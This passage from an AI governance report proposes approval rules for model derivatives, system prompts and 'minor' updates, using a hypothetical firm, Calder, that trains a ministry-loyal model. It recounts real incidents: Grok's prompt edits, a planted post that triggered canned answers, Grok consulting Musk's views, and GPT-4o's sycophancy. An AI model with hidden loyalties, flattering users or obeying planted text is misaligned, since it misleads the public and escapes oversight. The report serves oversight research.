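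The Commission sets no computing threshold for changes by the original developer. It considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, and it treats anything the provider later develops from that run as the same model, before or after release. This includes work that others do on the provider's behalf. On this reading, Calder's lawyers are right, because the ministry's assistant and the public chatbot are one model.

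But the Commission reaches this conclusion so that a provider can't escape its duties by fine-tuning a model and declaring the result a new product. The provider must keep its documentation up to date throughout the model's life and, if the model carries systemic risk, keep assessing and reducing that risk. In an approval agreement, the same definition would let Calder get consent once and rely on it for every later version, however different. The drafter should apply obligations to every version, as the Commission does, without letting one approval cover them all. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce its reading with fines, so companies will be familiar with the definition and may well propose it.

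A much lower compute threshold wouldn't help. Fine-tuning a model on ten million tokens of Portuguese contract law takes as much computing as fine-tuning it on ten million tokens that teach it to put a ministry's orders first. Any threshold low enough to cover the model that favors the ministry would also cover the contract law model and most of the lab's other experiments.

Fixed numerical thresholds also become outdated quickly, and the parties would have to keep renegotiating them. The European Commission's draft guidelines set the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10²² operations, and the final version raised it to 10²³ three months later, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick (*EU Commission*, 2025). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update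 its 2023 threshold for the most powerful models, and that it had not committed to doing so.

Computing records also don't always show that one model was derived from another. The guidelines tell developers to include the computing that went into the original models' weights when they estimate the total for a merged model. But a developer that distills a large model into a small one leaves out the computing used to train the large one. The small model may closely imitate the large one, including its loyalties, while the records show what looks like a small, separate project.

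### Derivatives that openly follow other rules

Leaders need no lawyerly argument to treat some derivatives differently, because the company states openly that its usual rules don't fully apply to them. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, covers "mainline, general-access Claude models". Anthropic adds that some models built for specialised uses "don't fully fit" the document, and promises to keep evaluating how best to make sure they meet its core objectives.

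Stating this limit is sensible and honest, but the limit leaves a gap in any approval right that covers only the document's text. If a keyholder had to approve every amendment to a document like this, the company could leave the text unchanged and train a new model outside its scope, and the keyholder would have nothing to approve. The right has to attach to models, and each model that doesn't follow the main specification needs its own written specification, even if only the keyholder sees it.

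OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a limited scope. It describes how the company meets Californian and European safety rules, not how its models should behave, and it applies to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It applies to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. For models under the EU rules, OpenAI will update its safety report if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, for example because further post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities. These are risks of severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. A derivative that is no more capable than its parent but more willing to help monitor protesters could therefore fall outside this framework, as it could the company's Preparedness Framework.

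Different rules also apply to helpful-only versions. Forethought noted in 2025 that employees at leading labs had access to these models. It expects companies to restrict that access as the models become more dangerous, though the restrictions may not apply to chief executives. This would look like tighter security, but it could leave only a few senior people with access to the least restricted model.

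Government customers raise a different problem because they may be more powerful than the company. This market has grown quickly in the United States, according to a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation. In August 2025 the federal purchasing agency signed agreements covering ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and that year the Pentagon made deals worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. The same government decides on export licences for chips, enforces competition law, and issues the security authorisations that determine which products agencies can buy. The commentary cites no case of an official asking for a model with a hidden loyalty, but it warns that officials would not need to ask, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants.

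The agencies now able to test models for such loyalties belong to the executive branch, which has little reason to look for a bias in its own favour. The think tank proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, either inside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, or in a new body. The evaluator would test whether models put the law above any particular official.

A keyholder reviewing a government derivative could apply that standard. Officials will object that a private body shouldn't decide what an elected government may buy. They have a point, because governments do lawful work that a public chatbot should refuse. Calder's ministry may have a court order for each person it monitors. The keyholder should answer that it is judging only whether the company may train a model to do this work, under what limits, and whose orders the model will refuse, and not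 the ministry's policy. Where the work is classified, the keyholder will need staff with security clearances. If the government grants those clearances, it has some influence over who reviews its own purchase, so the agreement should require the company to withhold the derivative until a cleared reviewer is available.

### The inheritance rule

An agreement can avoid the puzzle of when a copy becomes a new model by treating every copy the same way, whatever anyone calls it:

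> Any model that the company, or anyone acting for it, makes from a covered model is also a covered model, whether it is made by further training, add-on weights, merging, or training on a covered model's answers. Before running such a model, the company will record it and its parent or parents in a register. Each descendant needs its own approval, even if its parent is approved, before it does work for staff or customers and before its weights leave the company's control.

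The clause mentions add-on weights because engineers can fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. They train a small set of extra weights and load it alongside the approved ones. A company could then truthfully report that it had not altered the approved model.

Labs use their existing models to write training material for the next ones, so a clause that includes training on a covered model's answers would make almost every new model a descendant of an old one. That does no harm, because descent by itself only requires the company to add an entry to the register. It also ends the argument over whether a successor is "new". The rule does need to exclude publicly accessible synthetic data, because the internet is full of text that models wrote and a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. The Commission leaves this data out of its computing estimates for the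 same reason.

Calder's register for the year might include these entries:

| Derivative | Parent | What Calder does with it | When it needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry assistant | Approved public model | Gives it to the ministry for surveillance work | Before the ministry gets access |
| Helpful-only copy | Approved public model | Tests it for weapons knowledge in a closed environment | Not while the research exemption applies |
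| Phone model | Helpful-only copy, by distillation | Puts it in a consumer app | Before release |
| Blend | Public model and ministry assistant, merged | Uses it to answer staff questions | Before staff get access |

The phone model shows why the register has to record parents. Without that record, the model looks like a small, harmless product, and a reviewer with two days might check only its spelling and speed. A reviewer who knows that it learned from a model with no refusals will check what it refuses. The blend has one approved parent and one that may not be approved. It should get whichever review is stricter, because Calder's own staff consult it and it may have picked up some of the ministry assistant's habits.

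A register entry should be short enough that engineers will fill it in truthfully. It should list the parent models, the date, the person who ordered the work, the purpose, a hash of the weights and the location of the training data. Auditors looking for hidden objectives do much better when they can examine that data. Ideally, the company's training system would create the entry automatically and block any job that doesn't have a parent listed. This wouldn't record runs started on other systems, so the keyholder would have to find those by other means.

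Calder could also let a contractor train the copy, or let the ministry do it through Calder's own fine-tuning service, and then say that the derivative isn't Calder's. The phrase "anyone acting for it" covers the contractor. For the ministry, the Commission's guidelines treat control over the weights as an important factor in deciding who has modified a model, and give customers' fine-tuning through an online service as an example. As long as the weights stay on Calder's machines, Calder should register the derivative. Once Calder copies them onto the ministry's computers, neither the company nor the keyholder can see what happens to them, so the handover itself needs approval.

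Applied literally, this rule would require separate approval for every small customer's fine-tune, and a popular service might produce thousands. A keyholder could instead approve the service as a whole, including the data it rejects, the tests each result must pass and the filters that stay in place. This is a weaker check, because nobody can predict from the service's rules how each fine-tune will turn out. That is easier to accept for a derivative that answers one dentist's emails than for one that a ministry, a police force or Calder's own leadership will use, so the keyholder should always review derivatives for those users individually.

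### The research exemption

If approval were required before anyone could run a derivative, the 2024 experiment would have been impossible. No keyholder would approve a coding assistant trained to insert security holes, and the researchers didn't want approval to use it as one. They wanted to see whether they could remove the habit. An exemption for such work needs conditions that someone can check:

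A derivative may run without approval as long as nobody uses its output except to study the model, it has no connection to the company's live systems or to customers, and the register lists a date, no more than 90 days ahead, when all access to it ends. A derivative of an exempt model keeps its parent's end date.

The last sentence stops Calder from restarting the clock by making a new copy. Without it, an engineer could do so every three months with a minute of fine-tuning, and the exemption would never run out. A team that needs more than 90 days can ask the keyholder for an extension, which gives the keyholder a reason to look at the project. When the exemption expires, the company should cut off access but keep an archived copy, because deleting the weights would also destroy the evidence of what the model did.

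Each condition can be interpreted too broadly. Calder might give 400 engineers a helpful-only copy "to study its effect on productivity". Even if the study is genuine, the engineers are writing real code with an unapproved model. A practical test is to ask what would happen if the copy disappeared overnight. If that would delay a product launch and not just end an experiment, staff are using the copy for work. Studies of how useful a model is at work will fail this test almost by definition, so they should go through the limited, monitored approval meant for early use by staff.

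The ban on live connections would not stop a team from exporting every message that staff sent last year into a closed environment and letting the model read them there. The model could then tell a manager which staff had been complaining, without ever touching a live system. A complete ban on real data would be a mistake, because replaying records of past work is one of the better ways to find out how a new model will behave. The company could instead record in the register which real data goes into the environment, and get consent first when the data concerns identifiable people. Everyone who can read the results should also be on a list of named users.

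The register would also expose the most worrying case, in which a chief executive "evaluates" a helpful-only model by asking it for advice on removing a hostile director. The executive could easily call this research, since it does show what the model will say. Under the clause, acting on the advice would be a use other than studying the model, but nobody could prove that from the register. It would be simpler to limit access to exempt models to people whose job is to test them, and to let executives read the test reports like everyone else.

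A company may also cite European law to argue that a model is only research. Besides its two research exclusions, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that affect the rights of people in the EU or are essential to a product or service for others. On that reading, a model that screens job applicants in Europe is no longer just research, even if no customer has ever seen it. The Commission judges each case separately, so its examples won't settle every dispute, but a company would find it awkward to describe the same model as a product to EU regulators and as an experiment to its keyholder.

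### The reviewers' workload

Requiring approval only at promotion also keeps the keyholder's workload manageable. Suppose Calder does 2,000 fine-tuning runs a month, and a competent review takes one person two days. Reviewing every run would take 4,000 reviewer-days a month. At 20 working days each, that is 200 reviewers, who would spend most of their time on experiments that Calder would soon discard. If 30 of those runs lead to a promotion, reviewing them takes 60 reviewer-days, which three people can do.

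These figures are invented, and some promotions would need much more than two days. If five of the 30 were as serious as the ministry assistant and took ten days each, the total would rise to 100 reviewer-days and the keyholder would need five reviewers. Even if every promotion took ten days, 15 reviewers would be enough. The estimate depends much more on what triggers a review than on how long each review takes.

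Because approval at promotion comes late, the keyholder should also see a flagship model's plan before post-training. The late timing matters less for derivatives. Calder used about 20 chip-hours on the ministry's assistant, plus the time its staff took to prepare the examples. If the keyholder refuses, Calder can train another version with narrower limits the same week. The bigger problem would be a promise already made to the ministry, so the company should tell its customers that any delivery date depends on approval.

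Two days is enough for a review only if the reviewer can quickly see what has changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways to measure this. One compares the scores of parent and derivative across a range of abilities. The other puts the same questions to both and compares the answers one by one. The second suits a keyholder better, because two models can get the same score while differing on the questions that matter. If the ministry's assistant and its parent agree on 960 questions out of 1,000, the reviewer can spend the two days on the other 40. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't say how much difference should count as a new model, which they regard as a matter of policy. A keyholder that reviews every promotion can start without a threshold, but it will need some rule for small updates to models already in use, or a company could split one large change into many small ones.

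Promotions also tend to arrive together. If Calder submits ten in the week before a product launch, reviewing them would take 20 reviewer-days, but three reviewers have only 15 that week. Calder could then say that the keyholder is holding up the company. If each register entry included a planned promotion date, the reviewers could anticipate the rush and start reading early.

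## System prompts and other changes made without training

In August, Calder edited its public chatbot's system prompt to favour the company's side on a pending AI bill. The inheritance rule covers every model that Calder makes from an approved one, but the edit did not create a new model, so there was nothing to enter in the register.

### How a system prompt steers a model

A model receives the system prompt and the user's question as one text, which it continues with an answer. Developers train their models to rank the parts of that text. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a ranking with the system prompt first, then the user's messages, then the model's own earlier output, and last anything a tool returns, such as a web page. If the system prompt forbids copyrighted material and a user asks for a picture of Mario, the model should refuse.

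Training therefore teaches a model to obey whatever text is in the top position, and the company writes that text afterwards. A keyholder who approves only the training is approving a model that has learned to follow instructions nobody has written yet. Developers intend some trained rules to hold whatever the prompt contains, and OpenAI's specification puts its basic prohibitions at such a "root" level. But OpenAI can override rules at the level below by editing its system messages, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares the safety practices of nine AI companies.

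Most such edits are ordinary product policy. Neumann and colleagues note that Anthropic's prompts for Claude once allowed creative writing with sexual or violent themes, within limits, and some months later prohibited graphic versions. They also note that developers rarely report systematic tests of what their prompts do. Some researchers want models to write their own standing instructions, based on what worked in earlier tasks. A prompt could then change daily without any employee editing it, so an agreement should treat a model's edits to its own prompt as the company's.

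### Tools, filters, documents and routing

Another way companies can change a model's behaviour without training it is to change its tools and permissions. Suppose Calder's assistant is instructed to "help managers understand their teams". If it can open only the staff directory, it will list names and job titles. If it can also open everyone's messages, managers can use it for surveillance, even though its weights and prompt are the same.

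Calder could also switch off a content filter for a single customer's account, or add one that blocks any answer mentioning a particular lawsuit.

Many assistants also search the web or a collection of documents and base their answers on what they find. In February 2025, Willison, an independent AI researcher, described how a user of the social network X had planted a single post that changed the answers of Grok, the network's built-in chatbot. Whenever a question contained a certain nonsense word, Grok answered with a haiku praising an AI company. A company that chooses the whole collection can shape answers less noticeably by leaving documents out.

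Routing questions to a different model can also change the answers people get. Calder might have approval for a careful model that answers the public and for a cruder one that drafts advertising copy. If Calder sent every question about the AI bill to the advertising model, each model would still have its approval. Inside a company, a person may not be the one choosing the model, because, as Kwon and Casper point out, one AI system can decide which others to call on.

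### Grok in 2025

Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, failed publicly four times in 2025. xAI explained each failure, so outsiders have an unusually full record of how prompt changes go wrong.

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed an employee who had thought the change would help and had asked nobody. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Babuschkin also said Musk was not involved and that xAI had reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out. Babuschkin promised no new controls, arguing that the system was working because xAI let users read its prompts. Letting users read the prompts did expose the instruction, but it did not stop one employee from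 putting it live alone.

At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X to make it give a set response on a political topic. People who asked about things like business software got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised and admitted that it had bypassed the company's existing review of prompt changes. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, to add checks that would prevent employees from changing a prompt without review, and to run a monitoring team around the clock. It did not name the person responsible, and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted that it also did not explain how the person had obtained such access. Grok's replies said that a rogue employee was responsible and that it was probably not Musk, but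 they are worthless as evidence, since nothing suggests the chatbot had any record of who edits its prompt.

In early July 2025 xAI instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) dates the edit to the weekend of 5 July, while a programmer who spoke to Fortune (2025) dated it to Monday 7 July. On Tuesday 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line that day, and Willison first guessed that this line and the media line had caused the posts.

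xAI's own investigation reached a different conclusion. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) recounts, the company traced the behaviour to an update late on 7 July in code that feeds the bot. For 16 hours the update brought abandoned instructions back into use. Staff experimented with the instructions to find the harmful ones and settled on three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The fault was "independent of the underlying language model", xAI wrote in the apology that iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes. xAI announced that it had removed the old code and rebuilt the system, and promised to publish the new prompt.

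In May, xAI said the public could review every prompt change. But the line about offending people does not appear in the prompts xAI had published, according to Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, so people who read those prompts in July were not seeing the text in use.

Some observers doubted that a prompt could explain so much. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI must have been looser about safety in general. If Bicking is right, a sentence that is harmless in one model's prompt can be dangerous in another's, and a keyholder can't judge a prompt without knowing which weights it will be used with. Prompts clearly did change Grok's politics, though. The New York Times put the same questions to different versions of Grok, and The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that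 its answer on the number of genders went from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to two on 11 July. A version for businesses, without xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

In the last case, no one has found an edit. Within days of Grok 4's release on 9 July, users saw it searching for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reproduced this on the first attempt by asking which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Its displayed reasoning included a search of Musk's posts, and it answered "Israel". When Willison asked which side "one" should support, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides. The Decoder reported that Grok also looked up Musk's views when asked about abortion and immigration, but not when asked for the best type of mango.

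Willison got Grok to print its system prompt and search tool instructions, and neither mentioned Musk. One software architect thought the habit of searching for Musk's views seemed "baked into the core of Grok", according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. xAI said it had investigated and mitigated "a couple of issues" with Grok 4, including this one. According to xAI, Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The company added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis", published the edit and promised to keep monitoring.

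Willison also thought the behaviour was probably unintended. The paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* still cites it in arguing that hidden loyalties deserve study, because a model in public use was consulting one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. For a keyholder, how a reviewer could have found the behaviour matters more than whether anyone intended it. Reading the prompt would not have revealed it. Someone had to ask the complete system political questions, with its search tool attached, and watch what it did.

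Outsiders caught all four problems because Grok was a public product, so they could read its prompt, its strange replies and the reasoning it displayed. The failures were also unusually crude, which made them easier to notice. By contrast, a user who asks Calder's chatbot about the AI bill gets a fluent, slightly one-sided answer and has no reason to complain. Nobody knows how many edits of that kind have gone unnoticed.

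Outsiders see even less evidence of changes to an internal system. If Calder's February model turns down a job applicant, the applicant sees a rejection letter but not the instruction behind it. Kwon and Casper add that staff with the right permissions may be able to edit an internal model's system prompt and tool connections themselves.

### Approving the whole configuration

An approval right that covers only weights would have missed everything xAI changed in these cases. The agreement could instead read:

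> The keyholder approves a configuration, which consists of the weights, every standing instruction the model receives, the code that assembles those instructions, the model's tools and permissions, its filters, the sources from which it retrieves documents, and the rules that decide which model answers. Approval covers only that combination. The company must get new approval before changing a configuration that staff or customers are using, unless this agreement lists the change as logged or free.

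The clause includes the code because, in July, an update outside Grok's current prompt brought back abandoned instructions. A reviewer could have approved every line of that prompt and still missed them.

When the keyholder approves combinations, it has to review only the ones Calder uses. With three sets of weights, four prompts and five sets of tools, Calder could build 60 configurations, but if it uses seven, the keyholder reviews only those seven. Calder has to ask before it uses an eighth.

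Employees and business customers also write their own instructions, far too many to review, so the keyholder can approve limits on them instead. For example, an engineer may tell the coding assistant to prefer short functions, as long as personal instructions like this cannot override the company's prompt. Once a team shares such instructions or uses them to make decisions about people, they become part of a configuration that needs approval.

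### Which prompt changes need approval

Companies edit prompts too often for every edit to wait. The agreement can sort them by what they do:

| Treatment | Example | Another example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the change | Favouring one side of a dispute in which the company or a named person has a stake | Dropping an instruction to refuse managers who ask to read staff messages |
| Live at once, logged, reviewed within 14 days | Giving shorter answers on phones | Offering a table when a user pastes in figures |
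| Free | Updating today's date | Correcting the customer helpline number |

Any change that doesn't clearly belong in the lower two rows should need approval first. The free row should contain only fixed fields, such as a date or a telephone number, whose format the installing software can check. Otherwise someone could put instructions in the field for the helpline number.

Mistakes are most likely in the middle row. Two of the three lines that xAI blamed in July were about tone and engagement, and a reasonable employee would have classified them as style changes. Each log entry should therefore include the model's answers, before and after the edit, to a fixed set of questions, including some about the company, its owners and current politics. The keyholder can then reverse a change that had larger effects than its wording suggested. How much the answers can shift before a change counts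 as material is a separate question, which also applies to retraining.

Deletions from a system prompt need the same sorting as additions. The line about independent analysis is all xAI described adding to stop Grok 4 from consulting Musk's views. Deleting that line from a long prompt would look like tidying up, but Grok 4 might well start consulting his views again.

Suppose Calder edits its prompts 40 times a month, and 25 of the edits need neither logging nor approval, 12 must be logged and three need approval. If a logged edit takes a reviewer half an hour and an approval takes a day, the reviewer's work comes to less than four working days a month. Calder's staff will first sort the edits into these groups, so the reviewer should also check a few from the first group each month.

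### Emergency changes

Sometimes a company can't wait a day. If users discover that a certain phrase makes the chatbot print other people's addresses, the company should block it within minutes. The agreement needs an exception for this, and leadership will be tempted to stretch it:

> To stop current or imminent harm, the company may change a configuration without prior approval. The software that installs the change will send its exact content to the keyholder at the same moment. Within four hours, a named employee will tell the keyholder what the harm is and why this change is needed. The change will lapse after seven days unless the keyholder has approved it.

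Existing law allows much more time than four hours. The AI Safety Index lists deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies need time to establish what happened in incidents that serious, but a keyholder only needs to know that a text has changed and why. July's faulty update was live for 16 hours, so under a 24-hour rule xAI could have sent its notice after the episode was over.

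It is safer to allow any kind of emergency change and make it temporary than to allow only changes that make a model more cautious. A limit to cautious changes would not have stopped the February instruction, which restricted Grok by telling it to leave out certain sources. The lab should always be able to return to the last approved configuration without permission, but it should notify the keyholder.

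If the keyholder hasn't decided by the seventh day, restoring the approved configuration might let the addresses leak again. The company should switch off the affected feature until it gets an answer, or ask for one written extension of seven days. This deadline puts pressure on the keyholder, who will need someone on duty at weekends.

Leadership could also declare one emergency after another. Suppose Calder declares nine in a 91-day quarter, each lasting the full seven days, with no overlap. Each notice includes a plausible reason, but Calder's chatbot has run on an unapproved configuration for 63 days, more than two thirds of the quarter. The keyholder should therefore keep a running total of emergencies and the days they last, as well as the notices themselves. The agreement could limit Calder to three emergencies, or 14 days in total, in any 90-day period. Beyond that, Calder could still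 return to the approved configuration or switch a feature off, but any new text would need approval first. A change that repeats the substance of an expired one should count as the same emergency, so that Calder can't get another seven days by rewording it.

xAI edited Grok's public prompts at least four times in about ten days that July, according to news reports and the edits that Neumann and colleagues reproduce. If it had declared each edit an emergency, it would have passed the limit of three in the second week. A lab under real attack might also pass the limit, so the keyholder could waive it after looking at the evidence. Real emergencies leave other records, such as user complaints, security alerts and messages between the engineers on duty. If a lab declares an emergency two days before a vote on the AI bill and has none of these records, the keyholder should call the lab.

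### What published prompts prove

Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, only Anthropic and xAI publish their system prompts. They were also the only two that did so in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024 and has committed to logging changes to them.

A published prompt shows what text the company is willing to defend publicly on a given date. If the company also publishes a dated history, anyone can see when a sentence appeared and ask why. Publishing also discourages lying about the prompt, since a leaked version that differs from the published one would embarrass the company.

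Publishing a prompt doesn't show that it is the one in use. Confirming that requires technical checks on the running system. xAI updated its public collection by hand, and Willison urged the company to have its software publish each prompt automatically when it went live. In July 2026 the index listed the collection's last update as December 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI had left its prompts unchanged for half a year or had stopped publishing the changes.

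Published prompts can also be incomplete. Anthropic's omit the descriptions of Claude's tools and don't cover use through the API. Willison found signs that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a hidden system prompt in the API, in addition to any prompt the developer wrote. Asking a chatbot to print its instructions is not a reliable check either. When one version of Grok seemed to refuse, Willison first suspected concealment, then added that the cause might be a display fault, or that the model might have been finding another version's prompt through its searches.

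Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Neumann and colleagues mention protecting proprietary methods and keeping users from finding ways around safety measures. But these reasons don't justify withholding the text from a keyholder bound by confidentiality. The keyholder should receive the full text and decide which passages the company may leave out of the public version.

Officials may already receive system prompts that the public can't see. The EU's code of practice tells companies to include the system prompt in the report they file on a model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed the code, although neither publishes its prompts. But the report contains the prompt in use when the report was written, and the company can change the prompt afterward.

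Publication is still worth requiring, partly because Calder's engineers can compare the published prompt with the real one, which they see in their work. If the published version lacks the paragraph about the AI bill, any of them can notice that something is wrong, even without knowing about the approval agreement.

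## Changes labelled minor

Calder's eleven updates under the heading "tone and reliability" never reached the keyholder because Calder's staff classified all of them as minor. They could do this without lying, since each label fairly described what the engineers were trying to do that week, and the agreement made the engineers' description final. A keyholder in this position can veto only what the company decides to send, so the people who classify the changes control which ones need outside approval.

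The people who label changes usually have a release date to meet. Calling a change material may delay an engineer by two weeks, while calling it minor has no consequences for the engineer unless somebody checks later. A chief executive who wants fewer changes to reach the keyholder therefore doesn't have to order anyone to mislabel them, because tight deadlines and no definition of "material" are enough.

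### What current law leaves to the developer

In California, a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not define "substantially modified". Large developers, those with group revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to require a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the report, but they don't have to publish how they decide this.

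Suppose Calder's framework treats a model as substantially modified only when it reaches a higher tier on the company's weapons and hacking tests. None of the eleven updates did that, so Calder does not have to produce a report. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about following the framework, but Calder's claim to have followed it would be true. Publishing the definition still has some value, because critics can attack a bad one, and the company must publish and justify any material change to it within 30 days.

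New York's RAISE Act contains the same test in nearly the same words. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a slightly fuller account, in which developers describe "in detail" how they handle the question. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the final version in March and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act also gives a new state office the power to make rules, which might one day include a definition.

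The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires a company to update its report to the EU's AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Examples include further post-training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use, if these materially change what the model can do or tends to do. When a company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the full risk assessment and the updated report before putting the change on the market.

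A keyholder can also borrow, almost unchanged, the code's requirement that a company list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its safety case would stop holding. If Calder and its keyholder had done this in January, they could have written that approval lapses when the model refuses fewer than 85% of managers' requests to read employees' messages. Nobody would then have had to argue in March about whether an update was "material".

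The code also covers some of the dangers that concern a keyholder. The examples companies must draw on when identifying large-scale risks include risks "from concentration of power", and the tendencies to look for include lawlessness. Retraining a model to put the company's chief executive above the law could therefore undermine its safety case, even if the model got no better at hacking. But the company still judges whether the safety case has been undermined.

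OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework restates a test from the EU code in a weaker form. The code excuses a company from its six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. Propensities are what a model tends to do, and affordances are what its tools and setting allow it to do. OpenAI's version excuses the update if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". That adds the word "materially" and leaves out propensities, which matter most to a keyholder. The document is a public summary, so OpenAI's full framework may be closer to the code. The document is also OpenAI's framework under SB 53, but it does not define "substantially modified".

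The tests for when a change requires a new report don't specify which earlier version a company should compare its model with. The EU code's six-monthly exemption does, because it depends on what has changed since the company last gave the AI Office its report, but it covers only those scheduled updates. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January and then changes it daily. In March it still doesn't have to disclose anything, because it judges each change separately. If its criteria compared each day's model with January's, the same changes would probably have triggered a disclosure within weeks. Kwon and Casper note that the EU's event-based test has the same weakness, because a company can call each change immaterial on its own.

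An appendix to the code also limits which models a company can use as a reference when it treats a new model as "similarly safe or safer". The company can skip some duties for the new model if it scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. But the reference model must have gone through the full assessment itself, unless it was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025. On a natural reading, a company can't justify a series of lightly checked models by comparing each one only with the one before it.

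### Three launches in spring 2025

Within five weeks in 2025, OpenAI and Google made three launches under labels that reduced what they announced or published. The companies gave ordinary, defensible reasons for the labels, and there is no evidence of bad faith in any of the launches.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o that ran ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually candid about how the update came to be released.

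The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. One change added a training reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

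The review's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's own specification discourages sycophancy, but the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reaction and later called this "the wrong call". It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". By Sunday 27 April the sycophancy was clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

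OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release even when the scores look good, and to announce subtle updates as well as large ones. It has announced subtle updates at least sometimes. For example, its *Model Release Notes* record a January 2026 change to GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality, made through the system prompt.

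A keyholder might not have stopped the GPT-4o update. A reviewer who saw only the scores would probably have approved it. One who also saw the testers' remarks and had no stake in the launch would have had a better chance of stopping it. The people who knew the model best sincerely expected a subtle change and got a large one, so a classification rule can't depend on what the company expects a change to do. The rule also has to apply to the combined update, because classifying each component separately would not have revealed the fault.

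The launch of GPT-4.1 raised the separate question of which models need a safety report. OpenAI released it on Monday 14 April without a system card, the safety report it usually publishes with its models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" (excerpted in AllSides, 2025). But the launch announcement presented it as a clear improvement, and OpenAI reported that paid graders preferred websites made by GPT-4.1 to those made by GPT-4o 80% of the time.

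Both statements can be true. OpenAI was already selling reasoning models such as o1, and the version of its Preparedness Framework dated the day after the launch gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models. OpenAI lists incremental updates and distilled models as covered only if they have "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Read literally, this leaves out large gains that the company expected, although the framework's general test could still cover them.

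The label did have a drawback for developers. When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT in May, VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported that it had scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Both o3 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored higher. GPT-4.1 did score a strong 0.96 against tricks collected from people. But developers had already been building products on the model for a month, and they would have looked for such results in a system card.

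Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model. It opened the model to free users of its Gemini app within days, and in early April began charging developers for a preview version. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because the release was experimental. Doshi said Google wanted to release the model in a limited way, gather feedback and publish the card once the model was generally available, and that it had already done safety testing, including attempts to make the model misbehave. Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch.

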